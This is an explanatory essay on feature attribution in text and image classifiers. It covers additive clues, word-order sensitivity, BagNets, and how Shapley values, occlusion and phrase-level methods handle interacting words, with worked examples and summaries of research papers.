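Suppose "wonderful" is three times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, "dull" is four times as frequent in negative reviews as in positive ones, and the two classes are equally common. If a review contains both words and nothing else informative, the odds that it is positive are 1 × 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.43.

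Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. "Wonderful" adds ln 3 = 1.10 to the log-odds and "dull" adds ln(1/4) = −1.39, for a total of −0.29. Each word adds the same amount in every text, so the words are independent clues in the strict sense for the log-odds. Converting the log-odds to a probability introduces a small interaction, here −0.02, as such a change of scale usually does.

### Independence in the data and in the model

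Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of each other in texts of the same class. This implies, for example, that a positive review containing "special" is no more likely than other positive reviews to contain "effects", which is obviously false. Clues still add up in the model's score however badly the texts violate the assumption, because the adding is a property of the model.

Violating the independence assumption does distort the score. Suppose "special" and "effects" always occur together and each is twice as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones. The second word adds no evidence, so the correct odds of a positive review are 2 (a probability of 0.67). Naive Bayes counts the evidence twice and gives odds of 4 (0.80). The predicted class is still right, but it becomes wrong if the review also contains a word that is three times as frequent in negative reviews, because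 the correct odds are then 2/3 and naive Bayes gives 4/3.

In practice, naive Bayes often picks the correct class even when features depend on each other. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, point out that a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, which it can do even when its probabilities are far off. They ran naive Bayes on 28 data sets, on subjects such as heart disease and chess endgames, and measured how strongly the features depended on each other within each class. Naive Bayes averaged 79.1% accuracy, against 77.2% for C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees. A lack of dependence between features did not explain this result.

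Domingos and Pazzani also prove that naive Bayes is optimal for learning conjunctions, where an example belongs to the class only if it has all of several features. With two features, a conjunction is the product x₁ × x₂, so neither feature has any effect alone. A sum of two weights can still reproduce every label if the threshold is higher than either weight but lower than their sum. An additive classifier's accuracy therefore shows that adding weights was enough to find the class, but not whether each clue means anything by itself.

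Logistic regression has the same additive score without naive Bayes's assumption about texts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* that the log-odds of the class are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Training sets all the weights jointly, so correlated features don't "double count", as O'Connor (2020) puts it in the lecture slides *Logistic Regression Classifiers*. In the example, the weights of "special" and "effects" would add up to ln 2, whereas naive Bayes gives each word ln 2. But if the two words always occur together, the training texts can't determine how to divide ln 2 between them. A reader then couldn't learn which word matters more in film reviews, even from a heatmap that showed both weights accurately.

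An additive model can also include interactions if its designer adds them as features. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of deciding whether a full stop ends a sentence. If the word is "St." and the previous word is capitalized, the full stop probably marks an abbreviation of "street", so one of their features equals 1 only when both conditions hold. The score is still a sum over features, but it is no longer a sum over individual words because this feature depends on two of them.

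### Single words and word pairs

Pairs of neighbouring words are the simplest features of this kind. If a linear classifier has one weight for "killing", one for "cancer" and one for the pair "killing cancer", the pair's weight is exactly the interaction between the two words when they are adjacent. Comparing classifiers with and without pair features therefore roughly shows how much interactions between neighbours matter for a task.

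*Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) makes this comparison with several linear classifiers. Its best all-round method, NBSVM, feeds the log ratios of naive Bayes into a support vector machine, which learns its weights jointly. The table gives NBSVM's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Single words | Single words and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, IMDb (50,000) | 88.29 | 91.22 |
| Film reviews, older set (2,000) | 87.80 | 89.45 |
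| One-sentence film reviews | 78.1 | 79.4 |
| Newsgroups: atheism or religion | 87.9 | 87.7 |
| Newsgroups: X Window System or graphics | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| Newsgroups: baseball or cryptography | 99.7 | 99.5 |

On the large set of film reviews, a classifier using single words gets almost nine reviews in ten right, and adding word pairs removes a quarter of the remaining errors. On newsgroup topics, adding pairs makes no difference beyond chance. Wang and Manning attribute this to topic keywords often being indicative alone, whereas opinions depend more on modified verbs and nouns. One of their examples is "killing cancer", a favourable phrase made of unfavourable words.

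The convolutional network that Denil and colleagues used for their saliency maps got 89.38% on the same IMDb reviews. It was built to preserve word order, yet a weighted sum of words and pairs beat it by almost two points. Reaching the network's accuracy therefore required no more than a weighted sum, though the network may have reached it in a different way. Reviews in this set average 231 words, so a few misread phrases rarely outweigh the rest. A misread phrase matters more in a one-sentence review, which may be why accuracy on those is ten points lower, though the training set was also smaller.

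### Reasons that people mark

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras cite an experiment with human annotators for the idea that clues in text classification are separate words or phrases. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko wanted to train classifiers with fewer examples by asking people for reasons as well as labels. Annotators read film reviews from the older set of 2,000 and highlighted *rationales*, words and phrases that "would tell someone to see the movie" or, for a negative review, not to see it. They were asked to highlight enough rationales to be convincing, but they didn't have to find every one and could skim the plot summary.

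One of the authors marked 1,800 reviews, with between eight and nine rationales in each on average. The team then made copies of every training review, each with one rationale deleted, and required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy. For a positive review x and a copy v, the condition is

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

where w is the list of word weights and μ a margin chosen by testing on held-out reviews. The left side is the occlusion score of the deleted phrase. The method thus trains the classifier to give each marked phrase a high occlusion score, with some violations allowed at a cost. Because the classifier is linear and uses only single words, a phrase's score depends on the rest of the review only where one of its words appears again.

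With 1,600 training reviews, rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of the reviews had rationales, accuracy was 91.7%. Labelling reviews and marking rationales took most people about twice as long as labelling alone. Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with the rationales deleted, which lowered accuracy, and on the rationales alone, which lowered it even more, so the unmarked text also contained evidence.

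The experiment supports treating phrases as separate clues better than it supports treating words that way. Annotators saw an example complaining that a film "makes watching Eddie Murphy a tedious experience". A reader can understand that phrase as a reason not to see the film without reading any other sentence, but "watching" and "Eddie Murphy" are not reasons on their own. The procedure also favoured separable reasons, because annotators could not use highlighting to show that one passage matters only in view of another. Zaidan and colleagues write that the reviews seem to call for features that put bits of praise and criticism into context.

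In a test with four of their own annotators, between 76% and 91% of each person's rationales overlapped with somebody else's. But when two annotators disagreed about a review's verdict, they sometimes marked the same passage as evidence for opposite answers. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". That passage contains clues in both directions, and the verdict depends on how they combine.

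In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) modeled how an annotator chooses what to highlight. Researchers still use the reviews to test explanation methods. According to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025), the reviews are useful because they are simple to classify, so when a model's rationales differ from people's, the cause is not the model's failure to understand the text. That simplicity also makes the reviews poorly suited to studying interactions between words.

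### Shuffling the words

BERT and its relatives can use word order, so a test on them is more informative than the accuracy of linear classifiers. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested three such models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They kept only examples that a model had classified correctly, with equal numbers from each class, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would give 50%. They then randomly shuffled the words of one sentence. In a second version, they swapped only two nouns, which keeps the grammar intact but usually changes the meaning.

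| What the model decides | Correct after shuffling (%) | Correct after noun swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| Whether a film-review sentence is positive (SST-2) | 84.0 | 97.8 |
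| Whether a passage contains the answer to a question (QNLI) | 89.4 | 94.3 |

Except on the grammar task, the models mostly gave the same answers to scrambled sentences, and their confidence hardly fell. On the grammar task, they sensibly called almost every scrambled sentence unacceptable, which left 50% of their answers unchanged because half of the originals were acceptable. The models can therefore detect word order, but they mostly don't use it on the other tasks.

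For film reviews, the reason is close to the naive Bayes picture. For each sentence that the model classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, Pham and colleagues used LIME to find the most important word, then looked it up in a list of positive and negative words. Sentences whose top word was positive were always positive, and those whose top word was negative were negative 94.4% of the time. They estimate that a single word can predict at least 60% of the labels. They also trained a model to spot swapped words before it learned each task, which made it more sensitive to word order and slightly more accurate on most tasks, but not on film reviews.

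Pham and colleagues also report that, on four of the six tasks, a word's contribution is "almost unchanged" after shuffling. The average absolute LIME score changed by 0.008 on these tasks and by 0.036 on the grammar task. This result is weaker than it sounds because they computed it only on examples whose label stayed the same through five shuffles, where order was least likely to matter. The average can also stay the same while importance moves from one word to another.

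A model can also be indifferent to word order without treating words as independent clues. On the question-and-passage task, Pham and colleagues found that 15 of the 144 attention heads link similar words in the two texts, such as "manage" in the question and "managed" in the passage. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. If the model relies on matches, "manage" interacts with the words in the passage, because it counts in favour of an answer only when the passage contains a matching word. Shuffling preserves this interaction because the match does not depend on position. Single-word scores therefore leave out something essential on this task, even though it had the highest accuracy after shuffling. Judging a translation likewise means comparing two texts.

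Later studies disagree about how much word order matters to language models. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reports that several groups trained models on shuffled text and still got strong results, while others found that scrambling makes models worse at predicting hidden words. *Black Big Boxes* (2024) adds the complication that the vectors encoding positions can preserve some information about word order.

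Much of the disagreement is due to differences in the task. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) tested large language models on pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical. In some pairs, both sentences contained the same words in a different order, so only word order could show which was grammatical. Accuracy averaged 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the others.

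By contrast, *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024) found that scrambling the words of the facts in a prompt had little effect on questions that require combining two facts. The paper raises the possibility that large models restore the original order internally. If they do, a scrambled sentence and the original end up as nearly the same input, and similar results on both don't show that a model ignores sentence structure. A stronger model could get those results by understanding the sentence.

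The same doubt applies to *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), which gave models scrambled chains of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, models still found the right answer 62% to 90% of the time when the words were in random order. When random words replaced the original ones, accuracy was at most 2.7%. Scrambling tokens instead of words, which breaks many words into scattered pieces, lowered accuracy to 1.3% for one model and 3.3% for another. These models need whole words to use a scrambled text, so a score per token can be too fine even where a score per word would make sense.

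### Photographs as bags of patches

Image classifiers can work well by adding up separate clues, which suggests that independence is not a property of language. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes a family of such classifiers, called BagNets. A BagNet divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into small overlapping patches. A deep network turns each patch into evidence for every class without access to the rest of the photograph. The class score is the average of this evidence over all patches, so it does not depend on how the patches are arranged.

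Using patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNets had the correct label among their top five guesses for 87.6% of the ImageNet test photographs. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels gave 80.5%, as good as AlexNet, which popularised deep learning for images in 2012. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to photograph the fish while holding it up. Brendel and Bethge remark that five loose wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

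For a BagNet, covering several distant parts of a photograph at once has the same effect as covering them one at a time and adding up the changes:

S(x) − S(x with all parts covered) = Σᵢ [S(x) − S(x with part i covered)]

S is the class score before it is converted to a probability, and the equation requires the covered parts to be further apart than the width of a patch. With two parts, the right side minus the left side is exactly the four-term interaction. If the parts are closer together, the equation can fail, because one patch may contain pixels from both parts and the network can combine pixels within a patch in any way. A BagNet adds up scores for patches rather than pixels, much as Zaidan and colleagues' annotators marked phrases.

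Brendel and Bethge used the equation to test ordinary networks, which can combine distant parts of an image. They divided each photograph into a grid of squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour, first one square at a time and then all together, which covered about a quarter of the photograph. They computed the correlation between the two sides of the equation for different sizes of square. In VGG-16, a network with 16 layers, parts more than about 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Deeper and more accurate networks such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 showed more interaction.

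A high correlation between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects doesn't show that the two are equal. If the joint effect were always half the sum, the correlation would be perfect even though the clues interacted strongly. Positive and negative interactions among many squares could also cancel out. But two other tests also indicate that VGG-16 relies largely on local clues. In one, Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that keep the local detail but lose the overall shapes. People found many of these hard to recognise, while VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The scrambling method doesn't work for the deeper networks, so there is no comparable figure for them.

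The other test used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to cover before giving it to a different network. With the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels covered, VGG-16's average probability for its leading class was 0.19 when the heatmap of the 33-pixel BagNet chose the squares, 0.25 with integrated gradients and 0.37 with plain gradients. For DenseNet-169 the figures were 0.36, 0.52 and 0.59. Heatmaps from a model that adds up independent patches thus located the parts that mattered to these networks better than the networks' own gradients did. DenseNet-169's probability stayed higher than VGG-16's in every case, which Brendel and Bethge take as another sign that deeper networks use relationships over larger distances.

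Whether clues can be counted separately therefore depends on the task and the model, so images and text don't divide neatly. The same pretrained language models ignored word order when judging film reviews but relied on it when judging grammar. On the same photographs, VGG-16 came close to adding up clues from distant parts of the image, while DenseNet-169 did not.

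## What single-word scores do when words interact

When two words interact, part of the model's output belongs to neither word separately. An attribution method still returns one number per word, so it needs a rule for assigning the joint part. Occlusion counts it in full for both words, and the Shapley value gives half to each. As a result, one method can show a word raising the output while the other shows the same word lowering it.

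### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his value in the early 1950s as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who had cooperated. For attribution, the players are the words and the proceeds are the difference in model score between the full text and the empty one. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the calculation as a procedure. Add the words to the empty text one at a time, in random order, and credit each word with the change in score at the moment it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

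φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of words and f(S) is the model score when only the words in S are present. The factorial factor is the share of orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Only this formula satisfies all four conditions in *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026). The scores add up to the change in output (completeness). Two words that make the same difference to every set of other words get the same score (symmetry). A word that never changes the output gets a score of zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs (linearity).

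The Shapley values are unique only for a given f(S). SHAP, a widely used family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, rests on a similar theorem, and Sarpong and Commey point out that this theorem also takes f(S) as given. Whoever applies the method still has to decide how to represent a text with missing words, and a different decision gives different Shapley values.

Chen and Guo make that decision by hand. They used FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1, to compare a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for this quarter with a neutral one about a "financial statement for this year". The first scored 0.94 and the second −0.04. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, as most readers would expect. Chen and Guo also prove that a word's Shapley value cannot be negative if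 the word never lowers the score in any context. "Good" does not meet that condition, because it can lower the score when it follows "not".

### "Not good"

The scores below are invented, like the earlier ones for this phrase, but "not good" now scores −1.5 instead of −2.

| Words present | Model score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not" and "good" | −1.5 |

The interaction is −1.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3. The two words can be added in either order. If "good" comes first, it raises the score by 2, and "not" then takes it from 2 to −1.5, a change of −3.5. If "not" comes first, it lowers the score by 0.5, and "good" then lowers it by another 1. Averaging each word's changes over the two orders gives "good" a Shapley value of +0.5 and "not" a value of −2.

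| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word on its own | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion | −1 | −3.5 | −4.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the output, because scoring each word on its own leaves out the interaction and occlusion counts it twice. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) rejects scoring words on their own with the example "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." Scored alone, "heartwarming" and "entertaining" would count as praise.

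For two words, the Shapley value adds half of their interaction to each word's effect on its own, so "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and "not" gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. In larger groups, every member receives an equal share of the group's interaction (Enouen and Liu, 2025, *InstaSHAP*). With three words, each also gets a third of what remains after subtracting the single-word effects and the pair interactions.

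The methods give "good" opposite signs because they make different comparisons. Occlusion compares the actual text with the same text without "good". Deleting "good" from "not good" would raise the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so occlusion gives "good" −1. The Shapley value averages this −1 with the +2 that "good" would add to a hypothetical text without "not", which gives +0.5. Both numbers are correct, but the +0.5 does not measure what deleting "good" from the actual text would do.

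With two words and equal weights for all four copies, LIME's linear fit also gives +0.5 and −2. Enouen and Liu explain how the methods are related: Shapley values in general are also the weights of a linear model fitted to copies of the text with words missing. This fit must match the full and empty texts exactly, and among the other copies it gives the most weight to those with very few words or nearly all of them. SHAP's scores therefore also rest on the assumption that effects add up, which LIME makes explicitly.

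### When either word is enough

Suppose a film review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and a classifier outputs 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, and the heatmap is blank even though the output is 1. Zhou, Booth and colleagues raised this case as an objection to deletion. The Shapley value gives each word 1/2, because whichever word is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half of the possible orderings.

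The Shapley values look better here, but they would be the same for a classifier that outputs 1 only if both words are present.

| | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for neither, first, second, both | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 |
| Occlusion, each word | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A typing error in "superb" would not affect the first classifier's verdict but would reverse the second's. Occlusion distinguishes the two classifiers and the Shapley value does not, although only Shapley values add up to the total score. Similarly, Enouen and Liu point out that when features are correlated in the data, Shapley values cannot separate synergy, where features matter more together, from redundancy, where they carry the same information.

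A longer list of scores can also hide which features depend on others. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where each feature equals 1 and has an average value of 0. Every feature gets a Shapley value of 1, even though x₁ contributes on its own and x₂ and x₃ contribute only together. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1, but setting either x₂ or x₃ to 0 lowers it by 2.

### Matching a translation to its source

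"Good" is favourable in most texts, but when judging a translation, a word may be neither favourable nor unfavourable by itself. Suppose the German source contains either *Hund* (dog) or *Katze* (cat), and the English translation contains either "dog" or "cat". Quality is 1 if the animals match and 0 otherwise, and all four pairs are equally common.

| | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| *Hund* | 1 | 0 |
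| *Katze* | 0 | 1 |

If an absent word is treated as unknown, the score is the average quality over the pairs that are still possible. With neither word known, the average quality is 1/2. It is still 1/2 if only "cat" is known, because the source could be either word, and the same is true for every other word. The interaction between *Hund* and "cat" is therefore 0 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = −1/2, which is the entire difference between this pair's quality and the average.

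A list of error words cannot work for this task, since "cat" is wrong in only half of its appearances. Every word is equally common in good and bad translations, so naive Bayes would give even odds every time. No weighted sum with a threshold gets more than three of the four pairs right. This makes matching harder than the conjunctions that Domingos and Pazzani studied, where a sum can reproduce every label.

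Attribution at a single input does produce scores. For *Hund* and "cat", adding the first word changes nothing and adding the second lowers the expected quality by 1/2, so each word gets a Shapley value of −1/4. *Hund* gets half of the blame even though that word is not wrong. Occlusion also splits the blame equally, giving each word −1/2. A different mix of examples can change the size of the blame without changing the split. If nine pairs in ten match, and the two matching pairs are equally common, as are the two mismatched pairs, the average quality is 0.9 and each word gets a Shapley value of −0.45.

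The equal split correctly describes the model score, because replacing either word would repair the match. Only the task makes the words unequal, since a translator can change "cat" but not *Hund*. An analyst can account for this by keeping the source fixed and scoring only the translation, which gives "cat" the full −1/2. This works well when only one word is wrong. In a longer translation, the translated words still interact with each other, and the −1/2 doesn't show which source word "cat" fails to match.

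### Context and partners

A word's attribution score can still depend on every word in the input. "Cat" gets −1/4 next to *Hund* and +1/4 next to *Katze*, and "good" gets 2 on its own and 0.5 after "not". Gradients also change with context, as when the gradient for "hate" shrank in Li and colleagues' sentence with "though".

A list of single scores does not show which words acted together, however. Take four words, with xᵢ equal to 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, and two models:

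A = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

B = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

With all four words present, both models output 2. In both, every word gets a Shapley value of 1/2, an occlusion score of 1, and an integrated gradients score of 1/2 from a baseline of zeros. Even together, these scores don't show whether the first word interacts with the second or the third. In Sun's fact-checking example, where the support came from matches between a claim and its evidence, this pairing was the explanation the user needed.

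The scores may not even show that the words interacted. A model in which "good" always adds 0.5 and "not" always subtracts 2 has the same Shapley values for "not good" as the model in the table. People who see both words highlighted will probably read them as a phrase, because they know English. They may be right about the model, but the scores would be the same if it only added the two words' separate effects.

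### What the theorems prove

For two words, a short calculation shows how much error is unavoidable. Let A and B be the changes in score from deleting each word and C the change from deleting both. An ideal pair of scores a and b would predict all three, with a + b predicting C. But whatever numbers one chooses,

|A − a| + |B − b| + |C − (a + b)| ≥ |A + B − C| = |interaction|

The total error for "not good" is therefore at least 3. Occlusion exactly predicts the effect of deleting either word alone, but is off by 3 when both are deleted. The Shapley values are off by 1.5 for each single deletion and exact for deleting both words.

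*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds of this kind for larger groups. For a product of d features, each 0 or 1, it bounds the total error over every set of features that could be deleted. It also bounds the errors from inserting features, for a sum of two products that share some features. The smallest possible totals, computed for 2 to 20 features, grow roughly exponentially. Continued growth at this rate beyond 20 features is a conjecture.

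The total deletion error nearly doubles with each added feature, but so does the number of possible deletions. The average error per deletion falls from 0.33 with two features to 0.18 with twenty. The bounds prove that no single-feature scores are perfect for these functions, but not that scores get worse as inputs grow. You et al. also prove that scores for suitable groups of features have no error on such functions. They describe the features as correlated, but the proofs depend on the function multiplying the features, not on how often the features occur together.

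Enouen and Liu prove that SHAP can always identify a model within a known class if and only if no model in that class contains an interaction. They suggest training an additive model, which sums one function per feature, on the same data and trusting SHAP if the additive model matches the original model's accuracy. They report that the gap in accuracy is large for images and language. A small gap would be weaker evidence than they suggest, because an additive model can match the accuracy of a network that combines its features, as it does on conjunctions.

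A text of d words has d Shapley values, computed from 2ᵈ − 1 averages. For a 40-word text, the Shapley values give 40 equations in more than a trillion unknown averages. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts from this mismatch. It calls an explanation informative if knowing it, in addition to the prediction, leaves a set of possible models that is less able to fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP is informative for decision trees of limited depth, given enough data points, but not for trees of unlimited depth.

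Günther and colleagues prove the same negative result for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, so interactions are not the whole reason. Their proofs concern tables of continuous measurements and rely on a deep tree's ability to behave one way at exactly the values used in the SHAP calculation and another way everywhere else. If words are recorded only as present or absent, there are no other values, so the result does not carry over to them directly.

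The best-known negative results have even less to do with interactions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes a little. Two invented models with a single feature show the difficulty:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

Both f and g go from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 1, so under completeness, x must get a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 1 raises f and lowers g, so a positive score doesn't show that more of the feature means a higher output.

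The general theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and a linearity condition, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The linearity condition is that, in an additive model, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Suppose the user has to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let the specificity be the chance of recognising a rising model, and the sensitivity the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the least favourable model of its kind. Then

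specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A fair coin toss already reaches this limit. The proof works because the scores also depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, far from the input. However the model behaves close to the input, one can adjust it elsewhere to give the feature any score.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to bend freely outside that neighbourhood, as ReLU networks can. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof extends to features with more than a few discrete values, which leaves out a word that is only present or absent. The theorem also does not cover gradients, occlusion or LIME, because they are not complete in general. It describes the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result about averages.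 For simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, the score has the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

Their experiments suggest that the worst case is not rare. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of the experiments used text.

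*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but is about ranking features by their overall importance across models trained from different random starting points. When some features are correlated, no such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This matters for claims such as "petal width is the most important measurement", but not for a heatmap of one model on one sentence.

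### The case for incomplete summaries

A defender of single scores can accept all of these theorems. The average income in a country doesn't show how unequal incomes are, and people still find it useful. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are statistics too, because they reduce a complicated function to a few numbers. No statistic answers every question, so one should ask which questions a given statistic can answer.

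Bilodeau and colleagues agree that an attribution is only a summary, so some pair of different models will always share the same scores. They object that the two models can differ in the very property the user asked about. They recommend stating the question and then testing the model directly, even if this takes many runs. They estimate that testing whether ten pixels of a watermark affect the output takes about 20,000 runs for a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

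The comparison with statistics doesn't fully justify current practice either. Bordt and colleagues write that attribution methods are all supposed to measure which features are "important" but give very different answers, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. The scores of +0.5 and −1 for "good" are a small example. An occlusion score has a clearer meaning because it is the result of an experiment that is easy to describe. A Shapley value is an average over many such experiments, most of them on texts that nobody wrote.

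Single scores suit some questions. Dhamdhere and colleagues mention checking whether a sentiment model relies on words associated with race, gender or religion. A high score for such a word is a good reason to investigate, whatever the word interacted with. A score of zero is weaker evidence that the model ignores the word, since a redundant word also gets an occlusion score of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the outcome. Their theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone.

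For translations, a heatmap might show which words the predicted quality depends on. In the matching example, it depends on both *Hund* and "cat". But a translator wants to know which word to change, and that is only "cat".

### Inserted and deleted words

Attribution scores also describe only what is in the input. Xie and Al-Moubayed found an AUC of 0.792 for inserted sentiment and 0.520 for deleted sentiment, but their experiment bears on this problem less directly than it seems from those figures. They scored features from a sparse autoencoder rather than words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Here it turned the hidden states in one layer of GPT-2 into 32,768 features. A simple classifier predicted the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and SHAP scored each feature's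 contribution to the prediction.

The test used 100 pairs of sentences. Deletions removed the only opinion word from a sentence, and insertions added an opinionated clause to a neutral one. The test checked whether the features that changed ranked above randomly chosen others. It also switched features off inside GPT-2 and measured the effect on the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The correlation between the scores and these effects was 0.54 for insertions and 0.25 for deletions.

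GPT-2's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs and 70% of the insertion pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. They conclude that a weak result in a deletion test does not rule out that some feature carries the effect.

The contrast has other possible causes. An added clause is a bigger change than a removed word, so the two conditions differ in size as well as direction. A ranking averaged over many sentences also reached 0.792 on insertions, so the good result did not depend on explaining the particular sentence. The paper gives a single figure for averaged SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, which coincide when the classifier is linear. If the classifier in this test was linear, interactions between the scored features cannot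 explain the failure on deletions. All the results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

A heatmap over a translation can't mark a word that the translation leaves out. If the source mentions a *Hund* (dog) and a *Katze* (cat) but the translation mentions only the dog, the natural word to highlight is *Katze*, which is in the source and is not an error.

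## Scoring word pairs and phrases

Some attribution methods score pairs of words or whole phrases, so an explanation can show which words affected the prediction jointly. A phrase score measures the total effect of a group of words, while an interaction score measures what remains after subtracting the words' separate effects. In the "not good" example, the phrase score is −1.5 and the interaction score is −3. The two scores can have opposite signs, which explains some of the disagreement between methods.

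### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs. The method takes a trained LSTM, a text and a phrase from that text. It splits every vector inside the network into two parts,

h = β + γ

where β comes from the phrase alone and γ from everything that involves other words. Multiplying the final β by the output weights gives the phrase's score, in the same units as the model score before its conversion to a probability.

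Weighted sums are easy to split, because each word's contribution goes to β if the word belongs to the phrase and to γ if it doesn't. An LSTM also multiplies values together in its gates, which is how words can interact. Suppose a gate has the value 0.5, of which 0.3 comes from the phrase and 0.2 from other words. It multiplies a value of 2, of which 1.5 comes from the phrase and 0.5 from other words. The phrase gets 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The remaining 0.55 of the product goes to γ, because other words had a part in it. For S-shaped functions such as tanh, the method averages over the orders in which the parts could arrive, as the Shapley value does. Leaving out the network's constant terms, the phrase's share is

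β′ = ½ [tanh(β) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(β + γ) − tanh(γ)]

In a review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "used to be" a strongly negative score and "my favorite" a strongly positive one. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all scored "favorite" as negative or neutral, which Murdoch and colleagues count as a failure. But a negative score from occlusion may be correct, as it was for "good" in "not good".

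Another test used film reviews containing a long phrase that human labellers had given the opposite sentiment to the whole review. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score. On a scale from 0 (no separation between positive and negative phrases) to 1 (complete separation), contextual decomposition reached 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, occlusion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33. This is a test of plausibility, because it measures how well the scores match people's reading of the phrases.

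Murdoch and colleagues calculate an interaction score by subtracting the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole phrase. These scores clearly separated favourable negations such as "isn't a bad film" from unfavourable ones such as "isn't very interesting", so the LSTM had apparently learned to treat negation as more than a sum of words. But the split into β and γ is approximate. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out a hard-to-measure error in how the method divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

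### Averaging over contexts

The formula for β′ contains γ, which depends on the rest of the sentence. The score for "favorite" therefore still varies with the words around it, as Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*. This dependence is a problem for interaction scores, because subtracting the parts' scores from the whole phrase's score only works if each part's score describes that part on its own.

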